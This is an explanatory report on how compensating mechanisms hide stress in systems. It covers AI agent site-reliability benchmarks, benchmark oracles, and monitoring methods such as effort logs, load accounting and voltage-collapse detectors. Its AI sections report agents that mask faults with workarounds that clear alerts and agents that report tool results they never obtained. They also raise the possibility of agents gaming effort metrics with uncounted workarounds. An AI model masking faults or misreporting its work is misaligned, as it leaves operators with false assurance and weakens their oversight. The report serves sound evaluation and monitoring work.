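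| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both | Mitigation after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 61.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 34.6% |

These figures are for runs without added *noise*, small unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. With noise, mitigation after a wrong diagnosis still succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases. Subtracting the "both" column from total mitigation gives the successes that followed a wrong diagnosis, which make up 16% to 32% of the successful mitigations in the table.

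An agent that misdiagnoses a fault may still repair it properly. The agents submitted their diagnosis before they started the repair, and some corrected themselves when the failure persisted. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 mitigation attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. In other cases, the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that worked, without understanding the cause. The written diagnosis is still wrong in all these runs, and an engineer who relied on it to prevent a recurrence would look in the wrong place.

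The agents tended to settle on the first anomaly they found. In one problem, someone had set a wrong password on a database, so a program that depended on it couldn't log in and kept crashing. Agents often blamed the program's low memory limit, although they had seen that the network connection worked and only the login failed. In another problem, the fault was a missing setting in the front end of a web shop. Stratus found a low memory limit in a different program and raised it. This repaired nothing, and the program would keep memory it didn't need unless someone reversed the change.

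The agents had more trouble with faults beneath the application. When Clark and colleagues simulated a failing disk, no agent identified it as the cause in any run without noise. The agents saw the read errors but attributed them to dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application.

The benchmark also includes metastable failures, which outlast the event that set them off. Each combines a bad setting in the application with a tight limit on its processor or memory. In one, callers give up after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, so a short burst of processor load starts a retry storm. The agents usually found the bad setting, because it shows up in records of individual requests. They almost never found the resource limit, which produces no errors of its own. Codex found it once, but then dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent identified both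 causes and how they interacted.

Some of these runs still ended with a working service because the agents corrected the setting and restarted the affected programs, which cleared the accumulated retries. In runs where nobody had found the resource limit, it was probably still in place. If so, the service had recovered with less spare capacity than its operators thought.

### SRE-Marathon: many faults at once

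An agent in SREGym deals with one problem at a time and does not have to detect that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over longer, busier periods. The agents ran three demonstration applications: two online shops and a train-ticket service. About sixty faults arrived during the first hour of each run and none in the last half hour, with around six active at a time during that first hour. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. The agent got a turn every two minutes and had to work out from a stream of alerts what was wrong.

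For each fault, the agent earned a third of a point for grouping the related alerts correctly, two thirds for also locating the cause, and a full point for also repairing it. The best of ten methods, Keep-agent, scored 41.3 out of 100. It combines fixed rules for grouping alerts with one call per turn to the model Kimi K2.5. Runbook, a script that uses no language model and looks up each alert in a table of standard actions, came second with 33.5. Tian and colleagues also tested nine of the methods with GPT-5.6 Luna, and none scored higher than 31.3.

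Most of the points came from grouping and locating. The script repaired the most faults, but only 2.4% of them, or about four across the three runs. The agents usually acted on the right program but chose the wrong remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, 44 of them on faults it never repaired. In another case, Claude Code identified the right program but made three failed attempts before rolling back the faulty change, and the benchmark removed the fault before the rollback could take effect.

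As faults accumulated, the agents wrote more without doing much more. ReAct's calls to the reporting tool rose from about 4 per turn to more than 35, while its calls to read data rose from 9 to 14. No method made more than about five changes per turn at any stage. In these runs, a long incident log was a sign of load but little evidence of repair.

Tian and colleagues also counted the user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, and compared the total with that from a run in which nobody intervened. In the table, 100% means that users were as badly off as they were without intervention. All the agents listed used Kimi K2.5.

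| Method | Actions in three runs | Faults repaired | Degraded requests, compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook (no model) | 179 | 2.4% | 111% |
| Keep-agent | 69 | 1.7% | 92% |
| RAG (one plan per turn from retrieved data) | 68 | 0% | 151% |
| ReAct | 46 | 0.6% | 87% |
| OpsMem (a diagnosis method) | 5 | 0% | 124% |
| ORBIT (keeps a record of open incidents) | 0 | 0% | 93% |

By this measure, RAG left users about 50% worse off than doing nothing would have. But the comparison is noisy. ORBIT took no action in any run, so its 93% must reflect chance variation between runs. OpsMem took only five actions, so it is unlikely to have caused a 24% increase unless one of them was very damaging. The result for RAG is harder to dismiss, because nearly half of its 68 actions targeted programs without an active fault, though the same method with GPT-5.6 Luna reached 93.5%. The evidence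 supports the claim that an agent can make matters worse, but it is not enough to rank the agents precisely.

Low repair rates under this load also give little evidence of how an agent would handle one fault on a quiet night. ReAct repaired half the faults in shorter runs with five faults, and 18% in runs with ten. The shorter runs also kept each fault active to the end, which gave the agent more time, so the difference isn't due to load alone. An agent gets only about two turns during a four-minute fault, and a human engineer might not repair many faults that short either.

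The models in both benchmarks are weaker than the strongest ones now available. Tian and colleagues chose theirs partly for their low price. According to Clark and colleagues, two newer products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, included SREGym results in their October 2026 releases. Stronger models will probably diagnose and repair more faults, but a higher score will mean more repairs only if the benchmark distinguishes repairs from workarounds.

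### What a benchmark counts as a repair

A benchmark's *oracle* is the check used to determine whether an agent diagnosed or repaired a fault. If the oracle only checks whether the alert has cleared, any workaround that clears it will pass. ITBench, a 2025 benchmark for automated IT operations, has this flaw. A simple loop that keeps restarting *pods*, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, can pass 8 of its 18 mitigation problems without repairing the defect.

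Clark and colleagues report this figure and credit it to *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the Stratus agent. Several of the people who wrote it had also helped build ITBench, so they were criticizing a benchmark they knew well. *STRATUS* also reports that its agent solved mitigation problems in ITBench and another benchmark, AIOpsLab, at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. This comparison shows which agent passed more problems, but a pass on ITBench doesn't always mean the agent repaired the fault.

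In both ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent can also find the programs that inject faults and switch them off. Sometimes this is the only real remedy, as when a tool creates a failure by dropping network packets. SREGym hides its fault injectors and mostly creates defects that an agent can correct, such as a wrong port number.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Can a workaround pass? |
|---|---|---|
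| ITBench | The alert clears | Yes, a restart loop passes 8 of 18 problems |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the live system is healthy | Less easily, since the check covers the fault as well as the symptom |
| SRE-Marathon | After the agent acts, the symptom disappears and stays away until the benchmark removes the fault | Yes, if it suppresses the symptom for long enough |

SREGym's mitigation oracle combines the success rate of user requests with the state of the programs and the cluster. For metastable failures, it continues monitoring to distinguish recovery from relapse. Each problem has its own check, so the quality of the verdict depends on how fully that check covers the causes. The metastable problems have two causes, and a check that covered only one could pass a partial repair.

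A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges each written diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the right component and avoided blaming healthy ones. The agent needs at least seven favourable answers. The judge agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. The same model powered two of the four agents tested, which could bias its judgments in their favour, though two other judge models agreed with it on 88% and 91% of cases.

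SRE-Marathon judges repairs with an oracle that is not a language model. The oracle gives credit if the agent acts on any program in the area the fault may affect, and the symptom then disappears and does not return before the benchmark removes the fault. A recovered symptom can therefore count as a repair. If the symptom never appeared, the oracle instead checks whether the agent corrected the faulty code or setting. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, an agent gets no credit for restarting a program because the symptom goes away and then returns. But the longest fault lasts about twelve minutes, and the leaking payment program takes six hours to fill its memory, so restarting it would count as a repair.

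The oracle was lenient in this respect, which makes it more striking that the agents got credit for almost no repairs. But it also required an agent to finish within minutes, and some faults, such as a slow connection to another program, may have left the agent with nothing it could repair.

### Masking shown in tests and masking inferred

The ITBench result directly demonstrates masking, since the alert clears while the defect remains. It shows that a restart loop can mask a fault, but it doesn't measure how often AI agents choose to act like one. The fabrication study demonstrates a different kind of masking, in which the agent's report looks normal although the tool behind it has failed. The agents in that study did this themselves in 17.3% of runs with a fault, but the tasks were short and involved no service to keep running.

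No experiment here shows an agent keeping a service's indicators steady for weeks while the service's reserve runs down. The benchmarks are too short to show this. SREGym stops a run after half an hour, and SRE-Marathon's runs are planned to last 90 minutes. One result looks like the same pattern over a shorter period. With GPT-5.6 Luna, OpsMem cut degraded requests to 77% of the no-action level without repairing any faults. It may have relieved symptoms and left the causes in place, but results varied enough between runs that chance could explain much of the difference.

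The case for long-term masking therefore rests on inference. Agents have workarounds that clear alerts, some checks accept those workarounds, and once an alert clears, nobody has a reason to look further. Each step is plausible, and retries and restarts in conventional automation already work this way. Nobody knows how often this happens with AI agents in production. Operators' incident records could show how often if they listed each workaround and whether anyone later removed the cause.

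### Restoring service before finding the cause

Restoring service first is sound practice. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 failed requests a minute, a restart takes two minutes, and finding the cause takes an hour. Restarting before diagnosing the fault reduces the failed requests from 60,000 to 2,000. Some failures also need a restart as part of the repair. In SREGym's metastable problems, the full remedy is to lift the resource limit and then restart the application to clear its backlog.

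The benefit depends on somebody looking for the cause afterwards. If the fault comes back every six hours and the agent restarts the program each time, then after seven and a half days the 30 restarts will have caused as many failed requests as the hour of diagnosis would have. Each restart also causes so few failures that they may never trigger an alert. Meanwhile, traffic may grow and the restarts become more frequent, until the program fills its memory too quickly for restarts to help.

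A restart can destroy evidence too. Zhao and colleagues point out that an operational action changes both the system and the evidence available for later decisions. Restarting the payment program clears the memory that would show what had filled it. Saving a copy of that memory first would take a little longer, but engineers could still restore the service quickly and find the fault.

Workarounds also complicate the handover to a person. Rayo and colleagues found that trouble in managing automation can lead to late, large and abrupt transfers of control. An engineer who takes over the payment service after a week may find a higher memory limit, a second copy and redirected traffic, all added by an agent as it solved each day's problem. The engineer then has to work out which of these changes matter before starting to fix the leak. Stratus can undo an attempt and try another, and Clark and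 colleagues credit this ability for its high mitigation rate. This removes the changes left by failed attempts, but it is less likely to remove a workaround that cleared the alert, because the cleared alert marks that attempt as a success.

A team can keep the agent's speed and lose less information by recording restoration and repair as separate events. The agent may close the alert, but the incident stays open until someone has removed the cause or decided to accept it. The team can also limit how often the agent may restore the same service before it has to call a person. With a limit of three, an engineer would hear about the leaking program within a day. The count has to include every kind of workaround, because an agent that has used up its three restarts could otherwise raise the program's memory limit instead.

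## Detecting hidden stress from measurements

Counting an agent's workarounds is a form of *passive monitoring*, in which an evaluator reads measurements from a running system without disturbing it. The most useful measurements are the compensator's effort, its remaining reserve, the condition of the worst-served users, and the flow of work between components.

### Effort logs

An effort log records every compensating action: retries, restarts, failovers (switches to a backup), added machines and manual overrides. Each entry needs a time, a component and a reason. The evaluator divides the number of actions by the amount of work, because a service with twice the traffic will normally retry twice as often. The evaluator then plots this rate beside the indicator that the compensator protects. If the rate rises while the indicator stays flat, the system may be under hidden stress.

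*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) shows this pattern in a small experiment with an AI agent. The agent had to record an invoice in a simulated business system, where a tool might carry out an action but report a timeout. The agent was told to retry without checking. As timeouts became more common, so did other faults. Each row of the table covers 25 runs.

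| Chance of a misleading timeout | Invoice recorded correctly | Runs with duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 32% |
| 20% | 96% | 52% |
| 35% | 96% | 76% |

A supervisor who saw only the success rate would think the agent was coping well at every fault level. In a second task, the agent had to send a customer exactly one welcome message, and success fell from 92% to 64%. Duplicates counted as failures in this task, so the success rate reflected the retries. When the software around the agent checked before each retry whether the action had already happened, duplicates in the invoice task fell from 76% to 20% at the highest fault level. The experiment used only one model and two tasks, so the percentages may not apply to other agents.

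Comparing effort with outcomes can also help identify the fault. Suppose callers retry failed requests up to twice, and these retries raise the load on a database by 11%. If attempts fail independently, 10% of attempts fail and users see 0.1% of requests fail. If a dead disk blocks the same requests every time, users see 5.5% of requests fail.

Failed actions are another possible gauge of stress in AI agents. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's working history consisted of failed actions and the resulting error messages. On simulated household tasks, a small model succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failures in the history and in 6.7% of runs where failures and error messages made up at least 40% of it. Most of this gap probably reflects harder tasks or weaker runs. With everything else kept the same, inserting failures into the history lowered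 success by only 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text did. A high share of failures can still be a useful sign of trouble, even if the failures cause little of it.

Effort alone doesn't show how much more the compensator can do. It also stops rising once the compensator reaches its limit, so a chart that begins after that point shows a flat line.

### Reserve and time to saturation

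For many resources, such as memory, disk space or machines, reserve is the limit minus current use. If the limit can change, the evaluator has to estimate it. In the server room, capacity is the heat load divided by the valve opening. A load of 60 units with the valve 75% open implies a capacity of 80 and a reserve of 20. The servers' electricity use gives a good estimate of the heat load.

Time to saturation is the reserve divided by the rate at which it is shrinking, but the estimate depends on which trend is extended. Suppose fouling removes 2 units of capacity a week from a coil that started at 100. After ten weeks the valve is 75% open, up from 67% five weeks earlier. Extending the valve's trend in a straight line gives another 15 weeks before it is fully open. Extending the trend in estimated capacity gives 10 weeks, which is correct. The valve's trend overestimates the time left because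 the valve opens faster as the coil loses capacity.

No trend can predict a sudden fault, and the reserve may differ from one fault to another. Greece's grid operator used a program that simulated possible failures and calculated a separate safety margin for each. *Investigation of a Local Indicator of Voltage Emergency*, by Vournas, Sakellaridis and colleagues, lists the program's results for 23 July 2007, when demand passed 10,500 megawatts. The margin was more than 200 megawatts for most failures but zero for the loss of a line that connected 955 megawatts of generation near Athens. Five other failures with zero margin would have had only local effects. A single margin for the whole grid would have hidden these differences.

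The Greek operator could calculate these margins because it had a detailed model of its grid. Few cloud services have a comparable model, and subtracting traffic from capacity can overstate their reserve, as with the database vulnerable to a retry storm. How far an estimate can be trusted depends on the cases used to check it, as with the compensatory reserve measurement in patients.

Measuring reserve also doesn't guarantee an alarm. Huang and colleagues cite an AWS outage in October 2012 that began with a memory leak. AWS was monitoring memory use, but no alarm went off, because accurate alarms were hard to set for a system whose normal use kept changing. An alarm on the estimated time until memory ran out might have worked better than a fixed threshold, but irregular memory use would have made that estimate noisy too.

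### The worst-served users

Distributional reporting means publishing results for the worst-off components and user groups along with the average. The evaluator calculates the failure rate and the slowest response times for each customer, region and machine, then lists the worst results. This would reveal the application in AWS's example whose latency rose by 40% without triggering the alarm on average latency.

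Small groups produce misleading results by chance. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 100 requests, and every request has a 1% chance of failing. Three or four customers will still see failure rates of 5% or more. The evaluator can wait for more data, or check whether the affected customers share a component. Zhang and colleagues took the second approach with Deepview. It reduced unexplained disk failures at Azure from tens of thousands to several hundred and cut detection time to under ten minutes.

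A breakdown by group is still incomplete if the measurements come only from inside the service. AWS gives the example of a network fault between two of its data-centre zones. Some connections from programs in one zone to a database in the other fail. The machines, the load balancer and the database all pass their health checks, so no automatic failover starts. Only a check that follows the same path as customers' requests would detect the fault.

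*Muslim* (2026) describes a similar problem in a voice assistant. The machine that runs the AI agent can stop responding while the website still works normally, so checking the website doesn't detect the outage. The agent therefore sends a regular signal to a monitor outside both the machine and the website, and a missing signal indicates an outage. The developers also collect errors that the agent suppresses to keep a conversation going, because the signal continues during those errors.

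When an AI agent's output is the product, a monitor may have to read that output. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a daily check of what an agent system produces, designed to catch output that looks plausible but is wrong. The check is read-only because an earlier audit program that also applied fixes had caused three incidents.

### Detectors for gray failure

Panorama, a detector by Huang and colleagues that uses programs' reports about one another, found gray failures and raised few false alarms. During 25 hours of normal operation, it issued 797,219 verdicts. Only 705 were "unhealthy", all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. Panorama slowed the monitored systems by less than 3%.

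An early version of Panorama missed one failure in ZooKeeper. A corrupted message had stopped the part of ZooKeeper that processes requests, but other parts kept adding requests to its queue, and Panorama counted each accepted request as a sign of health. The queue had room for more than two billion requests, so it was unlikely ever to refuse one. Huang and colleagues changed Panorama to treat a request as pending until its result arrives, and to count too many pending requests as evidence of failure.

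Panorama's assessments also depend on the condition of the programs that report errors. When one overloaded program reported a healthy server as unhealthy, reports from the others outweighed it, but Panorama wrongly classified the server as unhealthy when many programs were overloaded.

*Hybrid Monitoring for Early Fault Detection in Cloud-Native 5G Systems* (2026) tested a detector that measures delays between the machines running a mobile network's software. The detector found slow or irregular connections within 2 to 10 seconds, while common monitoring tools often collect data only every 15 to 60 seconds. However, the researchers tuned its alarm thresholds on preliminary runs in the same test system, and they expect other systems to need different thresholds. The detector may therefore not work as quickly in a new system until it is calibrated.

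### Load accounting

Load accounting checks that work leaving one part of a system appears somewhere else. Over any period, the following should hold:

work received = completed + refused + passed on + growth of the backlog

Suppose a service receives 1,000 jobs a minute, completes 960 and refuses 10, and its recorded backlog grows by 10. That leaves 20 jobs a minute unaccounted for. They may be in a queue that nobody measures, in another team's service, or lost. Comparing these counts can reveal a skipped operation, which may produce no error. In its study of silent failures, *When Errors Become Narratives* treats such omissions as a separate class.

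The balance has to include people. If an intensive care unit receives eleven bed requests and accepts ten patients, the emergency department's count should include the eleventh patient and the nursing hours that patient needs. Manual corrections and tasks passed to another team are fairly easy to count, but postponed tasks are harder because they often leave no record unless staff write them down.

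*SpraySense* (Krebs, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied load accounting to networks for training AI models. Switches in these networks spread each large transfer evenly over many paths. If a damaged link loses some of the packets (small units of data), the sender retransmits them, so the data still arrives complete but late. In a simulated network with eight paths, one link that lost 3% of its packets made the slowest 1% of transfers take at least 14.7% longer than on a healthy network.

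SpraySense counts how many packets arrive by each path. If N packets use k paths, each path should deliver about N/k. A link that loses a fraction p of its packets leaves a deficit of

p·N/k

while the random variation in the count grows only with the square root of N/k. A loss one third as large therefore takes about nine times as many packets to detect. The tests agree closely with this. Detecting a 1.5% loss without errors took 7,000 packets per path, and detecting a 0.5% loss took 60,000.

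In a test with real switches, Krebs and colleagues made one link start losing 1% of its packets before the twelfth of 20 transfers. SpraySense identified the fault as soon as that transfer ended, although ordinary packet-rate measurements showed no distinctive change. In a simulated network with 64 paths, it detected a 1.5% loss within one step of model training and a 0.5% loss within five.

SpraySense works because the expected share of traffic is known in advance. Most services have no comparable expected value, since one user's click may produce three database calls and another's thirty. SpraySense also cannot detect faults on links that carry no traffic, so a broken backup link would go unnoticed until traffic was sent over it.

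### LIVES and failed restoration

Another approach is to check whether each compensating action still works. In 2008, Vournas and Van Cutsem introduced LIVES (Local Identification of Voltage Emergency Situations), a detector that does this for power grids. It uses measurements that a load tap changer already has, namely the customers' voltage and the timing of its own steps.

Let a be the rise in customers' voltage that a tap changer's own step produces, and b the fall caused by the steps of all the other tap changers in the same interval. The net change is

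ΔV = a − b

In a healthy grid, a is larger than b, and the voltage recovers. When b exceeds a, the tap changers start to lower the voltage instead of raising it. Vournas and Van Cutsem showed that, under simplifying assumptions, this reversal happens before the grid reaches the maximum power it can deliver.

Real measurements are noisy, so the practical version compares averages:

1. LIVES starts after a tap step if the voltage is still below its permitted band and the tap changer has not reached its limit.
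2. It calculates a moving average of the voltage over one tap interval, which was 8 to 12 seconds in the tests. Each average then includes exactly one step.
3. At each step, it stores the current average as a reference.
4. If the average rises above the reference, LIVES resets and waits for the next step.
5. If the average stays below the reference for a whole interval, LIVES raises an alarm.

The table shows simulation results. The Greek test used a simpler version that required the voltage to fall after two steps in a row.

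| Simulated case | First alarm | Collapse | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic test grid, heavy load | 54 s | 102 s | 48 s |
| Same grid, 240 MW less load | 753 s | 825 s | 72 s |
| Same grid, a further 30 MW less | none | none | – |
| Greek grid, 2007 peak | 600 s | 620 s | 20 s |

These warnings leave too little time for an operator to investigate, but an automatic system could use them. In the Greek simulation, disconnecting 93 megawatts of demand after the alarm prevented the collapse.

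*Local Identification of Voltage Instability from Load Tap Changer Response* (Weckesser, Papangelis and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method for tap changers whose intervals vary. This version, eLIVES, fits a line to the voltage measurements and raises an alarm if the trend is downward and the transmission voltage has also fallen by more than 5% of its nominal value. In a severe case, its alarms came 16 to 38 seconds before those of a fixed threshold on transmission voltage. One of them was false. eLIVES raised no alarm in a barely stable case.

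In a barely unstable case, eLIVES raised no alarm at one location because the tap changer there repeatedly brought customers' voltage back into its band. The transmission voltage fell below 90% of nominal after 402 seconds, and the tap changer used its last step at 477 seconds, but customers' voltage did not start its critical decline until about 680 seconds. A detector of failed restoration can't give a warning while restoration is succeeding, even if the compensator is one step from its limit. A chart of the tap position would have shown the tap changer running out of steps.

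Nordberg (2025), in *Efficiency of blocking OLTC automation, and its impact on LTVS*, reported that Sweden's grid operator tested LIVES on a model of its own grid. Without intervention, the simulated grid collapsed after 467 seconds. Blocking the tap changers after an alarm delayed the collapse to 528 seconds, and moving them back a step delayed it to 589. Nordberg concluded that these measures cannot keep an unstable grid from collapsing on their own, and that LIVES sometimes signals instability in a stable grid. *A Survey of Voltage Stability Indicators Based on Local Synchronized Phasor Measurements* finds LIVES-type methods suitable for triggering emergency action, but recommends other indicators for estimating the margin beforehand.

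The same idea could apply to software. If restarting a leaking program used to keep it healthy for six hours, then four, and now two, the restarts are losing their effect, even if each one still clears the alert.

### More metrics, more false alarms

An evaluator who adds all these measurements will also add false alarms. If a team monitors 100 quantities and each triggers a false alarm every 50 days on average, the team averages two false alarms a day and may start to ignore alarms. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the checks that Meta runs while it releases new software. Engineers stopped investigating checks that were often wrong. Other checks became outdated because nobody adjusted them when the services changed.

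Over one year, Meta reduced the false positive rate of these checks from 12.1% to 2.7%. Engineers could replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see which real incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Meta also improved the default checks, since most teams never changed them, and added checks on other services that a release might affect.

Many of Meta's checks compare machines running the new software with machines running the old version. This cancels out daily changes in traffic, but it would also cancel out a slow loss of reserve that affects both groups. An evaluator looking for hidden stress therefore needs a fixed baseline as well. Requiring two signs to appear together, as eLIVES does with its two voltages, can reduce false alarms, but a stricter rule may miss some real problems or detect them later.

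### When effort becomes a target

Rewarding people or agents for keeping an effort metric low may lead them to lower it without reducing the effort. An agent penalised for restarts could switch to a workaround that nobody counts, and a team penalised for manual overrides could stop recording them. The metric would then look healthy because adaptation was hiding the stress, as already happens with the indicator it was meant to check.

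Wang and colleagues propose rewarding agents during training for valid actions as well as for completing the task. This may produce better agents, but it would make the share of failed actions a less reliable sign of stress, because an agent could also lower that share by avoiding actions that might return an error. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using effort to decide when to investigate, without scoring anyone on it. Load accounting provides another check. It compares records from both sides of a handover, so a team that hides work on one side would also have to change the other side's records.

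### Incomplete logs and unknown compensators

An agent's own log may omit important information. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an action appears in the log from whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries and results does well on the first measure but badly on the second. The agent's written summary is an even less reliable record of effort, given that the agents Kaynar and colleagues tested often reported results they had never obtained.

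Some failures leave no log entry. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested a workflow built with LangGraph, a framework for AI agents, in 19 failure scenarios. In three, the workflow skipped a step and continued without an error or warning. The paper's own system logs every change of route, so its compensation is easy to count.

A record that the agent does not write is a safer source than the agent's own log. *AgentSight* (2025) uses an operating system feature to observe an agent's network traffic and its requests to the system. An evaluator can compare that record with the agent's log and investigate any action that appears in only one of them. The record shows what the agent did on that machine, but not what happened on a remote service after the agent called it.

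The log will also omit compensators that nobody knows about. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists built-in error handling in several agent frameworks, including an optional Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. A team that adds its own retries may not realise that another layer is already retrying. Comparing the number of requests sent with the number received can reveal this. If a program records 100 calls but the database receives 124, something between them is probably repeating requests.

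That comparison fails if the hidden compensator has had nothing to correct yet, or if it works entirely inside one component. A backup power supply that has never switched on leaves no log entries, and its reserve is unknown until someone tests it or the power fails.

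## Detecting hidden stress by testing

Testing can measure reserve capacity that normal operation never uses. The evaluator raises the load, limits a compensator or slightly changes a setting, then records how the system responds. Testing is riskier than monitoring normal operation because a system with little reserve may fail during the test.

### Raising the load until something saturates

A *ramp test* measures reserve by increasing the load until the reserve is used up. In the server room with the clogged coil, the evaluator could use portable heaters to add 5 units of heat at a time. A clean coil would hold the temperature until the heaters added more than 40 units, but a coil with a capacity of 65 would reach its limit after one step. The suction experiments on volunteers were also ramp tests, and the experimenter could end them at any moment by releasing the suction.

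For a computer service, the steps could be:

1. Record the normal load, the compensators' effort and the results users get.
2. Raise the load slightly and wait until effort and backlogs settle.
3. Repeat until effort stops rising or users' results get worse.
4. Lower the load in the same steps, and note where the results return to normal.

Each step has to last long enough for slow limits to act. In one of the voltage-collapse simulations, a generator's limiter acted about 70 seconds into the run. A test with 30-second steps could overstate the output such a generator can sustain.

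Lowering the load after a test matters most for services prone to metastable failure, because they may stay overloaded after the test stops. In an example from Charapko, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750, but once overloaded it recovers only when the load falls below 500. Before running the test on a live service, the evaluator needs a proven way to cut the load well below normal.

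### Capping or removing a compensator

The evaluator can also keep the load constant and limit the compensator. Suppose the evaluator caps the server room's valve at 80% open. A clean coil can still deliver 80 units of cooling, and a coil with a capacity of 80 can deliver 64, so both meet the 60 units needed. A coil with a capacity of 65 delivers only 52, and the room warms by 3.2 °C. This test checks for a minimum reserve without adding heat, and the evaluator can end it by lifting the cap.

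Switching a compensator off entirely shows the failures it was hiding. In the earlier example, where 20% of attempts at a database fail independently, switching off retries would cut users' success rate from 99.2% to 80%. Evaluators should normally do this in a copy of the system so that real users don't get the failures. They should also account for the database looking less busy without the retries. If a compensator acts rarely, the effect of removing it may take time to appear. For example, blocking restarts of the leaking payment program would reveal nothing for up to six hours.

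Removing a compensator can also show that it is keeping a failure going. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Callers wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. After a 200-second surge to 20 requests a second, the queue was still full 600 seconds later because retries used up the server's spare capacity. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would shrink by 0.5 a second on average and empty in about 200 seconds.

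### Small probing signals

*Active fault diagnosis* adds a small test signal to a system that is still under control. Evaluators can use it to distinguish a heavier load from weaker equipment, which they can't do from the controller's effort alone. For example, two server rooms can both be on target with the valve 75% open, even though one has a clean coil and 75 units of heat to remove, while the other has 60 units of heat and a fouled coil with a capacity of 80.

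In the earlier notation, y = d + g·u. If the evaluator moves the target from zero to r, the loop settles at

u = (r − d)/g

so the effort changes by

Δu = r/g

The disturbance d has dropped out. The evaluator knows r and measures Δu, which gives g, and the original effort then gives d.

Suppose the evaluator raises the target by 2 °C, so that each room needs 5 fewer units of cooling. The valve closes from 75% to 70% in the room with the clean coil and from 75% to 68.75% in the other. Dividing 5 units by the change in valve opening gives capacities of 100 and 80 units. Lowering the target would also work, but it would use reserve capacity, and a coil near its limit might saturate during the test.

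The two valves differ by only 1.25 percentage points, so noise could easily hide the difference. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (Noom, Soloviev and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to choose better test signals. A program holds several candidate models of the system, such as one healthy and four faulty, and assigns each a probability. At every step, it picks the input that should best tell the remaining candidates apart, then uses the response to update the probabilities. In simulations of a system without feedback control, this method took a median of 78 measurements to reach a diagnosis, compared with 119 for a signal planned in advance.

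They then simulated a feedback loop with five very similar candidate models. Without a test signal, the program could not reliably identify the right one from the data. With a signal smaller than 1% of the loop's target values, it identified the right model with near certainty after 400 steps, while the outputs stayed close to target. This was a single demonstration, and the true model was among the candidates, which may not be the case for a real fault.

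Probing also doesn't have to interrupt normal work. *Active Fault Diagnosis for a Class of Closed Loop Systems* describes a method that keeps the original input running, while most methods of this kind have to cut it off. This method, too, has been tested only in simulation.

### Timing recovery after a small push

An evaluator can also disturb a system slightly and time its return to normal. For an ordinary queue, the recovery time directly measures spare capacity, because it equals the backlog divided by that capacity. A server that handles 10 requests a second clears a backlog of 20 in 4 seconds if it receives 5 a second, and in 40 seconds if it receives 9.5.

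Critical slowing down extends the idea to systems near a tipping point, where a small further change would send them into a different state. In the standard model, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse, a small deviation shrinks at a rate α that depends on the remaining distance λ to the tipping point:

α = 2√λ

Recovery takes twice as long when a quarter of the original distance is left, and ten times as long when 1% is left. Slower recovery also raises the variance of random fluctuations and their *autocorrelation* (the similarity between successive readings). Researchers therefore often look for these increases in existing records, without pushing the system.

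The best field evidence for directly timing recovery comes from tidal marshes. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* (2017), van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues moved clumps of marsh plants to different heights on the shore, so that seawater covered some for longer than others. They clipped half of the clumps to the ground and compared the regrowth with clumps they had left alone. Plants that spent longer under water recovered more slowly in two Dutch marshes and an American one.

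Thirty years of aerial photographs of the Dutch marshes showed the same pattern. Recovery slowed steadily as flooding increased, but the indirect signs, spatial variance and the similarity of neighbouring patches, barely changed until the plants were under water 32% of the time. The marshes tipped to bare mud at 43% and 47%. The trend in the indirect signs was statistically significant at only one of the two sites.

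Engineered systems can also recover more slowly from disturbances as they near a tipping point. *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (2024) reports measuring this effect in a laser, and suggests nudging an accessible setting when an experimenter cannot disturb the system's variables directly. Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2013) showed mathematically in *Calculation of the Autocorrelation Function of the Stochastic Single Machine Infinite Bus* that variance and autocorrelation rise in a model of one generator on a large grid as it nears its tipping point.

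### Why slowing down often fails as a warning

Records from natural systems are much less encouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes. Only four of the 18 plankton groups showed a critical transition, the kind of abrupt change that the theory covers, and most warning indicators did no better than chance. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always give these warning signals without a critical transition.

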